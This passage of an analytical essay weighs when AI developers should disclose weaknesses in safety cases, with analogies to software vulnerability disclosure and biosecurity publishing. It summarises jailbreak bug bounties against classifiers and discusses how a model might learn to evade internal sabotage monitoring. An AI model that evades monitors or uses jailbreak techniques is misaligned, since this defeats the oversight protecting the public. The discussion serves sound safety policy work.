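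This reason applies to some parts of a safety case better than others. A threat model may describe a weakness in public health or in human trust that no AI company can repair. But a developer can update a classifier centrally, so by Shevlane and Dafoe's own criteria a classifier is closer to a website than to a lock. They also leave out every benefit of publication other than security, including holding AI companies to account, which is one of the main reasons to publish a safety case. Their conclusion can show that a publication harms security, but somebody still has to decide whether its other benefits outweigh that harm.

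Researchers often justify a risky publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have them disregard that excuse and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule would change how AI companies decide whether to publish. A company that describes a weakness common to all classifiers because it expects its rivals to do so anyway gives those rivals the same excuse.

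### How quickly a fix must come

Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how long the fix takes. Suppose a developer knows of a weakness in its classifier, and 2% of attempts at misuse succeed if it keeps the weakness secret. If it published a safety case describing the weakness, 5% would succeed until the developer fixed it. Because outsiders had studied the problem, the fix would be better than what the developer would have produced alone, and only 1% would succeed afterwards.

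Suppose attackers make one attempt a day for 180 days. With secrecy, the expected number of successes is 0.02 × 180 = 3.6. With publication and a fix on day *T*, it is

0.05*T* + 0.01(180 − *T*)

This is less than 3.6 only if *T* is less than 45. Each day before the fix adds three percentage points of risk and each day after it removes one, so it takes three days after the fix to offset each day before it. Publication reduces harm if the fix comes in the first quarter of the period.

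The result assumes that attackers try equally often in both cases, every success does the same harm, and the fix takes full effect at once. It also assumes that if the developer stays silent, the developer never fixes the weakness and no attacker discovers it. Anything that happens after day 180 is left out. If the period were twice as long, the deadline would be twice as late. Changing the other assumptions moves the deadline a long way.

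| Change to the invented example | Publication reduces harm if the fix comes before |
|---|---|
| No change | Day 45 |
| Publication doubles the number of attempts until the fix | Day 20 |
| The developer would have made the same fix in secret on day 60 | Day 15 |
| Attackers would have discovered the weakness themselves on day 60, and the developer would not have fixed it | Day 135 |

Publication is hardest to justify when the developer would have fixed the weakness privately, because publication then has to make the fix arrive four times as fast. An external reviewer who read the full version might prompt a fix on day 60, with attackers still succeeding only 2% of the time until then. Publication would have to produce the same fix by day 15 to do better. The last row is where publication is easiest to justify. If attackers will soon find the weakness and the developer will ignore it, even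 a slow public fix is an improvement.

A developer can avoid this form of the trade-off by fixing the weakness before publishing, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The trade-off matters when the developer can't find a fix alone, or won't look for one without public pressure.

The temporary rise in attacks has a counterpart in ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets. This result doesn't establish how large the rise would be for an AI classifier, and the 5% in the example is only a guess.

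### How long skilled attackers take

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers and counted what they found. For the first of these bug bounties, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people, including experienced testers, to attack a prototype. Participants competed for prizes of up to $15,000 by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Novices would need one because making a weapon involves many steps and they can't check the answers themselves. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

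Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Under a stricter standard of similar detail, the best participant got answers to six. One entry initially appeared to succeed because a programming error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

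The prototype was so strict that it refused many harmless requests, which customers would not have tolerated. Anthropic then had to find out how much protection a more usable system would still provide. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several such systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this time with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

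| Defence | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks requests and answers separately | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | Average of 27 hours for the four that worked on all eight questions |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 100 hours for the only one that worked on all eight |
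| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | Average of 33 hours for all five |

The participants reported the hours themselves. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a fourth system, which also reads signals from inside the guarded model, nobody found a way to get answers to all eight questions that were comparable in detail to an unguarded model's. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

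The improvement from the first row to the second could easily be luck. At the earlier design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities instead of the two found. The third row adds more queries at nearly the same rate, so luck is a less likely explanation.

A bounty also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because it counts only the attacks its participants find. No participant found a jailbreak that made the system in the third row answer all the questions in similar detail to an unguarded model. Experts working outside the bounty did find one, using automated tools and substantial effort. In attack research generally, adversaries have usually found new ways past defences that once worked.

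Getting past a classifier is not always worth the effort, because some jailbreaks damage the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with a difficult science test. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The variation worried them because it suggests that attackers could develop a jailbreak that damages the answers less.

These studies compared different defences, not attackers who did and didn't know a defence's design, so they can't show how many of the 27 hours a full safety case would have saved an attacker. Anthropic's choices about what to publish suggest that it sees more danger in revealing specific details and unfixed weaknesses than in revealing the general method. Sharma and colleagues published their general method but left out some details to protect the system. Cunningham and colleagues described weaknesses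 in the earlier design in the same paper that introduced a replacement meant to fix them.

The closest thing to a comparison of attackers with and without access to a safeguard comes from Grover, an older model that writes fake news articles. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how the University of Washington team that built Grover also built a detector to catch its articles. When the team ran the articles through the detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect. The advantage shrank if the detector could train on many of the new articles. Access to a detector can therefore help an attacker evade it, and a defender can reduce that advantage by continuing to train the detector. But an attacker who can run the detector without limit has much more information than someone who has only read a description of it.

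### A chatbot that anyone can question

By Swire's criteria, secrecy is a poor defence for a public chatbot. Attackers can try repeatedly, see whether the model answered, and share a successful technique with others in minutes. Anyone willing to test the chatbot repeatedly can learn much of what a safety case would reveal about the classifier's behaviour.

Bounty participants found about one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 queries in the earlier design. A real attacker would also risk losing their account, which bounty participants presumably don't. The alarm in the invented safety case goes off after three blocked requests. If the attacker sent 53,000 queries in quick succession and the classifier blocked a tenth of them, the attacker would set off the alarm about 1,800 times.

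Swire had a similar debate with Aitel (2004, *Security & Obscurity*) on a security mailing list. Aitel argued that an attacker can run a program as many times as he needs. Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. His reply applies to AI companies that run models on their own servers. They can make probing slow and expensive but not impossible, and once one person succeeds, everyone he tells can use the same method.

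A description of the general design would probably save an attacker little of this work, because knowing that a classifier reads each answer together with the request does not tell him what the classifier misses. But a description of a particular unfixed weakness could save him nearly all of the work. People in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone would gain most. An expert might find the weakness in a week without help. The novice in the invented case might never find it, but he needs no expertise to act on a sentence about rare languages.

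A developer of a public chatbot therefore gives away little by publishing its design, its test methods and the weaknesses it has fixed.

### Monitoring that outsiders cannot test

AI companies also monitor what their models do inside the company, in case a model tries to sabotage its work or an employee misuses it. Members of the public can't test this monitoring because they can't send it inputs. In the extended version of Anderson's model, outsiders therefore contribute no testing here, so secrecy slows attackers by the full factor of λ without reducing the defenders' testing.

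Swire's hidden camera is the right comparison if the monitoring is silent. A dishonest employee whose actions trigger a silent alert doesn't learn which of them did it. A model may run thousands of times a day, which gives it many opportunities, but it learns nothing from a run that ends without any visible reaction. It can learn if the monitor blocks the action openly and the model can leave notes for later runs. It can also learn if the developer trains it on runs in which the monitor stepped in, because the training may teach it to evade the monitor rather than to avoid sabotage. Publishing the signs that the monitor looks for would let an employee or a model learn what triggers it without risking an attempt.

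A developer can keep secret the signs its monitor looks for without keeping everything else secret. Publicly stating that monitoring exists may deter an employee, as a visible camera deters a burglar, though nobody knows whether it would deter a model. Outsiders can also find mistakes in an argument without testing the monitor. METR had to read the questions in Anthropic's staff survey to criticise it as it did, and a reader could criticise a test of monitoring in the same way if the developer described how it staged the test and counted the results.

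The danger is that nobody outside the company finds the monitor's blind spots. External reviewers can reduce this danger by staging attempts at sabotage with the developer's help. In Anderson's terms, they add hours of testing by people who know the design, without revealing the design to attackers.

### After a thief has the weights

Once someone has stolen a model's weights, the only safeguard left is the model's trained tendency to refuse. The thief can test that safeguard as often as he likes on his own computers, where nobody can watch him or close his account. He can also alter the weights, and the developer can't patch his copy. A published description of how the developer trained the model to refuse might save him some time, but hiding it would not protect anyone for long.

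Secrecy is much more useful before the theft. A serious attempt to steal weights is expensive and risky, and a thief who sets off an alarm may not get another try, so each attempt is close to a first attack. Knowing in advance where the alarms are therefore helps him a lot. The controls should still work against someone who knows them, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but publishing their locations does little for the public and could help a thief avoid the mistakes most likely to get him caught.

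Theft also changes the break-even calculation, because the harm continues after the developer fixes the weakness that let the thief in. Suppose each success in the invented example does harm at a steady rate from the day it happens until day 180. Early successes then count for more than late ones, and the deadline for the fix moves from day 45 to day 24. If the harm lasted for years, the harm from almost any early theft would outweigh the benefit of better security later, and the developer should fix the weakness before disclosing it publicly.

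## What computer security learned about disclosing weaknesses

A rule against describing a weakness until developers have fixed it protects the public only if they do fix it. In the early decades of commercial software, companies often didn't. Someone who found a flaw could report it privately, but a company that expected nobody else to find it had little reason to hurry.

In the late 1980s and 1990s, people who found flaws in software began sharing them by email and through online bulletins such as Bugtraq, according to Hall and colleagues. Some practised full disclosure, publishing everything about an attack at once. This pressed the software's maker to fix the flaw and let customers protect themselves, but criminals could also use the flaw before a fix existed. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise in which the finder told the maker privately before publishing, but it left open who should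 decide when the private period ends.

For over a decade, Google's researchers let the company whose software had a flaw decide when the details would be published. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team therefore decided to publish the details of a flaw if the company had not released a fix within 90 days of hearing about it.

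Since February 2015, Project Zero has also offered 14 extra days to companies that are nearly ready to release a fix. It reported 1,927 flaws between then and July 2025. Companies fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a fix. It rarely allows more time, though it waited 216 days to publish Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

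Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. An attack on a modern phone or computer usually needs a chain of several flaws, and the team normally publishes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably find another flaw to use in place of the published one. The team says attackers reuse flaws published before a fix about as often as those published after one, with no substantial difference, but it gives no figures.

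### One flaw from report to repair

Until late 2026, a company that met the deadline got another 30 days for users to install the fix. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47 and publication on day 77. In July 2025 the team also began publicly naming the company and product concerned within about a week of each report. Willis (2025), who announced the change, said the notice contained nothing to help an attacker find the flaw. He wanted companies that build other firms' software into their products to know that a fix might be coming.

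A flaw in an audio decoder made by Dolby shows why they needed to know. Google's messaging app transcribes incoming audio automatically, so an attacker could exploit the flaw by sending a message that the phone's owner never opened. The researchers needed less than two days to find it and about eight person-weeks to build a working exploit. Google Project Zero (2026) gives the sequence of events:

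1. On 26 June 2025, the team reported the flaw to Dolby.
2. On 18 September, within the 90 days, the first fix reached ChromeOS, Google's laptop system.
3. On 8 October, according to the team responsible for Google's Pixel phones, Dolby sent them the patch.
4. On 15 October, Project Zero published the details.
5. On 12 November, Samsung became the first phone maker to ship a fix, 139 days after the report.
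6. On 5 January 2026, Google fixed the Pixel. The flaw had been public for 82 days.

Dolby met its deadline, but the deadline put little pressure on the phone makers that had to pass the fix on. Dolby also played down the danger in its advisory, and Android rated the flaw "Moderate" while Samsung rated it "Critical". Android has since changed its ratings. A later driver flaw in the Pixel was patched in 71 days, and Google Project Zero (2026) said this was the first time an Android driver flaw reported by that researcher had been fixed within the 90-day limit. Some fixes are still late. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were overdue and unfixed. Five were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and two had been waiting for 231 days.

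The team currently publishes 90 days after a report, but it will cut this limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. The table applies each limit to the Dolby flaw.

| Rule | Date of publication | Days public before the Pixel fix |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in force at the time | 15 October 2025 | 82 |
| 90 days | 24 September 2025 | 103 |
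| 60 days | 25 August 2025 | 133 |
| 30 days | 26 July 2025 | 163 |

The last three rows assume that everyone would have worked at the same pace. Supporters of short deadlines expect companies to speed up.

### Faster fixes and more attacks

There is good evidence that companies fix flaws faster when faced with disclosure. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, the chance that the company would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Flaws that become public early may differ from others in ways the records don't show, but the effect is large. It also fits Project Zero's experience, in which one company responded 40% faster over seven years of reports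 and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

Good evidence also shows that attacks increase after disclosure. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched data from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were still secret. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

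Supporters of disclosure can cite the 312 days during which defenders did not know what to look for, while supporters of secrecy can cite the rise in attacks after disclosure. Even if disclosure multiplied attacks by only a thousand, there would be more attacks in a single day afterwards than in the average ten months before. However, attackers tend to save secret flaws for a few valuable targets, so a count of attacks understates the harm done before disclosure. Many of the later attacks would also fail against patched computers. Neither study alone can settle whether disclosure is better, because that depends on how quickly a fix arrives, as in the break-even calculation for a classifier.

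Researchers also disagree about whether finding flaws makes software safer. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Rescorla argued that it might not. If a program contains a vast number of flaws, removing one hardly changes an attacker's chance of finding another, while disclosing it helps people attack computers whose owners haven't patched. Looking at public records of flaws, he found no clear sign that flaws were running out.

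*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 releases over seven and a half years and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. Of 140 flaws, 62% were already in the first version studied. Reports of these original flaws slowed from about one every 20 days to one every 42, and the researchers estimated that people had found about two thirds of them. OpenBSD's developers care unusually strongly about security, and reports could also have fallen because people were looking less hard. Still, the study shows that steady repair can reduce the number of old flaws in at least one large program, though nobody has shown the same for jailbreaks.

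### Volkswagen in the High Court

Some companies have asked courts to keep a flaw secret. A Dutch judge refused such a request over the Mifare card in 2008, but an English judge granted a similar one five years later. The English case concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that is supposed to stop thieves from starting the engine. Volkswagen, Audi, Fiat, Honda and Volvo used it. Flavio Garcia, who had helped break the Mifare cipher, and two colleagues had found weaknesses in the chip. They had told its maker of the weaknesses about nine months before they planned to present their paper.

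Volkswagen sued. It offered to accept a redacted version, but the researchers refused. In *Volkswagen v Garcia* (2013), the High Court in London granted a temporary injunction. The judge recognised the value of academic freedom but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. He was also troubled that the researchers had extracted the cipher from a program sold online, because he thought the program's makers had probably obtained it improperly.

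The paper appeared in August 2015, after negotiations, with one sentence removed. Volkswagen had delayed it by two years, which may have kept some thieves from learning the method but did little for existing cars, because the weakness was in hardware that the manufacturer could not update remotely. Since both sides accepted the loss of one sentence, a neutral reviewer might have suggested the same cut in 2013 and avoided most of the delay. A similar dispute could arise over a safety case if a developer wanted to suppress a whole section because one line in it was dangerous.

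### When many people can find the same flaw

The 90-day window was based on the assumption that a flaw would usually stay secret that long. AI has weakened this assumption because two people who point similar models at the same program may well find the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw for which the researcher had negotiated a five-day embargo. Others who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours. Attackers can also use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. In one case the article describes, this took 30 minutes, while experienced specialists used to need days.

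Several organisations have shortened their deadlines in response:

- From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days instead of 90, and lesser flaws after 45. It will negotiate a longer period for software that is hard to update and for flaws in internet standards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).
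- GNOME, a project that makes desktop software for Linux, moved from 90 days to 30 in August 2026.
- The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, disclose reports that appear to be AI-generated immediately. They assume that attackers probably know already. GNOME's security coordinator thought this too harsh on the people who write the fixes, as Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026) reported.

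Fixes have not kept pace with discoveries. The security company Tuskira studied nine weeks of reports from Anthropic's search of open-source software. Anthropic reported about 25 verified flaws a day, while maintainers, the people who look after each program, visibly fixed about 1.5. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within five hours, so they were not ignoring the problem, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) imply that by November Anthropic had reported about 5,100 confirmed flaws and maintainers had publicly fixed 217, or about 4%. The true share is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

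A deadline can motivate a company that has been putting off a repair, but it does much less for a volunteer with dozens of reports to read, many of them wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws. One open-source maintainer, writing on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), argued that immediate publication might reduce the burden, because a whole community could help with the repairs. Embargoes were already failing by accident, and overworked developers were pasting secret reports into public chatbots.

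Unlike these volunteers, an AI developer has paid staff and controls its own servers, so it has less excuse for missing a deadline. But other people's models may find weaknesses in its safeguards just as quickly, so it should not assume that an unpublished weakness will stay secret for 90 days.

### A confidential register in Europe

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report to European authorities any severe security incident and any flaw that attackers are already exploiting, even if there is no fix yet. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance. Manufacturers file through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* run by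 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national response team, which normally shares it with its counterparts wherever the product is sold. Under the act (European Union, 2024), ENISA adds the flaw to a public database once a fix is available.

Security experts objected while the law was a draft. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) warned that dozens of agencies would hold a live record of unfixed flaws, "creating a tempting target for malicious actors". The 56 signatories came from organisations including Google and Citizen Lab, according to the digital rights group EFF. They also feared that governments would use the flaws for spying. They wanted manufacturers to report flaws only after fixing them, and the law to forbid offensive use of the reported flaws.

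As with a safety case, the risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If 27 national teams each had an independent 1% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 24%. A leak would be less worrying than one from a general register of flaws, because somebody is already exploiting each of these flaws. But a flaw that one spy agency uses sparingly could do far more damage if thousands of criminals started using it.

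The EU has accepted part of this criticism. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the first team delay sharing a report, for example when the manufacturer expects a fix within 72 hours or when the report alone would let an unskilled attacker exploit the flaw. The first team can also withhold a report from any team that has suffered a break-in or seems unable to keep secrets. These rules limit copying between national teams, but the central platform remains a target.

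A regulator that collects full AI safety cases will face the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because the cases may describe weaknesses that no attacker has found. The regulator could reduce the risk by asking only for what it needs to judge the argument. In the hypothetical weapons case, the miss rate and the date of the planned repair would usually be enough. Inspectors could visit the developer's office to read the prompts that beat the classifier, so no government database would need to hold them.

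### Reporting flaws in AI models

People who find weaknesses in AI models have fewer established procedures to follow. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make three proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*:

- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules while testing, so that developers can reproduce and rank the reports.
- Developers should accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
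- The industry should build a shared system that passes each report to everyone it might affect.

The third proposal addresses a problem that the Dolby case also raised. If the finder of a jailbreak tells only one company, others with the same weakness stay exposed, but each additional recipient could leak it. Project Zero generally refuses to share its unpublished reports with third parties because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks and slow patches. A shared system for AI flaws could send every developer a test for the weakness and leave the most dangerous model outputs with the finder.

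Project Zero's reassurance about unfixed flaws also doesn't apply well to jailbreaks. A flaw in an audio decoder is only one part of an attack that takes specialists weeks to build, while a jailbreak may be a complete attack that anyone can paste into a chat window. Publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could therefore help many more people carry out an attack.

Anthropic itself found a different kind of flaw, which was that it had not run its biological weapons classifiers on contractors' traffic. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to its models through platforms for collecting human feedback, and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The Next Web reported that a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so nobody could spot the gap from the usual records. Anthropic admitted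 that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the outside companies that supplied these workers.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in those eleven months. Of the 1,197 conversations the model flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attack the model to test it. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, though it depends on one of the company's own models having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said it now thought other unknown gaps of this kind were more likely.

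Anthropic closed the gap in April and disclosed it on 14 August. Waiting for the fix was clearly right, because anyone who could get hired could easily have exploited the weakness. The further wait of three and a half to four and a half months is harder to justify on security grounds. Project Zero's rule at the time would have allowed 30 days after the fix. Anthropic may have spent some of that time searching for misuse, but meanwhile readers of the February report were relying on a verdict that the company had reason to doubt. Anthropic said it disclosed the gap partly so that other developers would check for the same one. Those developers could have started checking in the spring if Anthropic had told them privately.

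### What a deadline can achieve

People who set disclosure deadlines for software assume that the developer can produce a patch if it tries. Developers can patch some AI weaknesses but not others, so a single deadline would be too generous for some and impossible to meet for the rest.

| Kind of weakness | Example | What the developer should do by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixable in days | A setting leaves the classifiers off for some users | Fix it, then publish a full account |
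| Needs retraining | The classifier misses requests in rare languages | Restrict the affected use at once, retrain, then publish the old and new miss rates |
| No known fix | Determined experts keep finding new jailbreaks | Decide whether to limit the model, and publish the remaining risk without a working method |

A developer can fix some weaknesses in days, including wrong settings, badly chosen alarm thresholds and ordinary programming errors. It can correct them centrally, without the delay that left Pixel owners exposed. Anthropic will soon expect volunteers to repair serious flaws within 30 days, so it could reasonably accept the same limit for its own settings. If somebody is already exploiting the weakness, Project Zero's seven-day limit for such cases would be a better model.

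Retraining takes longer. The developer has to collect examples of what the classifier misses, train a new version and check that it doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. Ninety days may be reasonable, but users need protection in the meantime. The developer could make the classifier much stricter for rare languages and accept more wrongful refusals until the new version is ready. An early notice like Project Zero's could name the model and the date of the report, but should not mention rare languages. Before publishing, the developer should test variations on the original attack.

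Even when no fix exists, a deadline can stop the developer from postponing a decision indefinitely. By a set date, the developer would have to tell its external reviewer whether it will withdraw the model, limit who can use it, remove a dangerous capability or accept the risk. If it accepts the risk, the public version of the safety case should admit the weakness and explain why the conclusion still holds. The method of exploiting the weakness can stay private, because publishing it would help attackers without helping anyone repair the model. Project Zero does publish flaws that a company declines to fix, but people who run a vulnerable program can often switch it off or replace it, whereas the public cannot cut off somebody else's access to a dangerous model.

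Once people have downloaded a model's weights, even a weakness that retraining would fix belongs in the last row of the table. If a developer plans to release weights, its deadline for fixing any weakness in the model itself should therefore fall before the release.

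## What happened when dangerous biological research was published or withheld

Unlike software makers, biologists often have to decide what to do with dangerous information without a quick fix, because a vaccine or treatment can take years to develop, if one is possible. In 2003, two years after someone mailed anthrax spores to American public figures, many scientific journals agreed to screen papers for security risks. They left individual cases to each editor, and editors soon found them difficult to judge.

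### A gap in the protection of milk

Lawrence Wein, a Stanford business professor, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, calculated what might happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the American milk supply. Their paper resembled a safety case more than most biology papers do, because it described weaknesses in a protective system. It also recommended precautions, and Wein complained that neither the food industry nor the government was taking the threat of an attack seriously enough.

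The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper in late May 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the Academy to withhold it, calling it a "road map for terrorists". The journal delayed publication while the two sides met. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Wein had discussed the paper with officials and the dairy industry the previous autumn. He had also sent it to a health department official who asked for it, and when he got no reply, he assumed nobody objected.

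*Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the journal published the paper on 28 June without substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, argued that anything in it important to an attacker was already on the web. He thought that an informed public and state governments could help get companies to follow the government's food protection guidelines, many of which were voluntary. In an editorial passage quoted in Reason's *Bioterrorism*, he wrote that without open analysis the federal government might badly misjudge a danger. He already knew of scientists who planned to challenge some of the paper's conclusions.

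The department replied that if Alberts was wrong, the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences. This is a fair objection to letting a journal decide alone. But an official who suppresses a useful warning also escapes some of the consequences of that mistake, and is less likely to be blamed for it because few people will ever learn that the warning existed.

The delay kept little from a potential attacker. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2005), the paper had circulated widely as a preprint, and Wein made his case in the *New York Times* on 30 May while the journal was still holding the paper back. More than 500 newspapers eventually covered the story. The government's objection may have drawn more attention to the idea than the article alone would have, a risk Bostrom called an attention hazard.

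The Academy learned from the talks that dairies had improved pasteurisation since 2001, so the country might be safer than Wein and Liu had estimated. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association said that government scientists had studied the scenario in the 1950s and found that processing made the threat negligible, and that more recent research agreed. Neither study was public, so Wein had relied on experiments with other foods and reached a more alarming conclusion. If an AI developer withholds good test results, its critics could likewise conclude that its system is more dangerous than those results suggest.

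Detlefsen still thought the journal should not have published the paper. He argued that defenders of publication think only of organised terrorists, who may already know the facts, and forget disturbed individuals who copy what they see in the news. He wanted scientists and officials to review sensitive papers jointly, with a hearing if the government wanted to classify one without the scientists' agreement. He also worried that frightened customers would stop buying milk, so his objection mixed a commercial interest with a security one, as the trade associations' opposition to California's SB 53 did.

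No such attack on the milk supply is known to have followed. It is also hard to credit the paper with making milk safer, because the industry had been tightening security for several years before publication.

### Two bird flu papers

The health department had already ordered the creation of a permanent panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to advise on such disputes. It first met two days after the milk paper came out. In October 2011 it received two papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had shown that the virus could change in ways that let it spread between mammals. The American government had paid for both projects.

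On 21 November the board recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials, a restriction it had never recommended before. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction but decided the work was too easy to repeat, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The health department endorsed the advice in December but had no power over the journals, which delayed the papers voluntarily.

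In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered a group of mostly flu researchers, who preferred full publication on public health grounds. The American board met again on 29 and 30 March, read revised versions of both papers and questioned the scientists. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. They also thought the results could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation against flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable near-term misuse. They doubted its benefits, because the virus might change differently in nature and existing surveillance could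 not detect a dangerous strain before it spread.

New evidence persuaded some members, but the board also had fewer options. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said officials had told the board that they could not set up a way to share the details with only some people, which left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. So the March vote does not show that the board had come to prefer full publication to a redacted version. Several members, including the acting chair, Paul Keim, still preferred controlled access.

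### Why selected readers could not have the full text

In December 2011 American officials had promised to try to set up a secure system for legitimate scientists around the world. By March they had given up, for several reasons:

- Export controls exempt the results of basic research only while scientists share them freely. When the two teams agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption. Even the foreign experts who advised the board in March could read the papers only after both governments had issued licences, and they had to hand back their copies, according to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012).
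- Freedom-of-information laws in other countries stood in the way of a quick system for selective release, as the director of the National Institutes of Health told the board.
- Under an agreement reached in 2011, countries share flu samples in return for some of the benefits of the research. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where the virus had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a refusal to share.
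- Nobody had settled who would hold the text, who would vet present and future readers, or what would happen to a reader who passed it on.

The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reprints the February group's conclusion that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, because a mechanism for it would be hard to create quickly and the health need was urgent. The group thought the world might need such a mechanism later.

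The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* judged in 2013 that the government might overcome these obstacles with enough money. The government already had a possible model in its vetting of scientists who handled the most dangerous pathogens. In 2007 the board had recommended planning for restricted publication, but the government had largely ignored the advice. When the flu papers arrived, the board had to design a system while two journals waited. David Relman, one of the dissenters, complained of having to decide "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

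Kawaoka's paper came out in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. Fouchier first had to obtain a Dutch export licence, although he believed his work was exempt as basic research. His employer later sued to establish that scientists did not need one. A court ruled for the government in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because the government had already granted the licence, which left the question undecided, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

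The editors of *Nature* announced that they would not again consider redacting key details or restricting access to selected readers, while the editors of *Science* supported an international system for doing so.

AI companies have avoided most of these obstacles so far. A developer owns its safety case and can show it to an external reviewer under contract, as Anthropic did with METR. But a reviewer in another country might need an export licence, and a government office that receives the full version might have to release it under transparency laws. A developer should settle these questions before it finds a weakness that it urgently needs an outsider to assess.

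Like AI reviewers, the board had ties to an organisation with a stake in its decision. The National Institutes of Health had funded the flu research, managed the board and funded many of its members. Imperiale admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending a funder, but said he had followed his conscience. Michael Osterholm, another member, complained that officials had invited speakers who favoured publication. A panel chosen by the party under review may reach the right answer, but critics who disagree with its decision have little reason to trust it.

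### A sequence held back until there was a treatment

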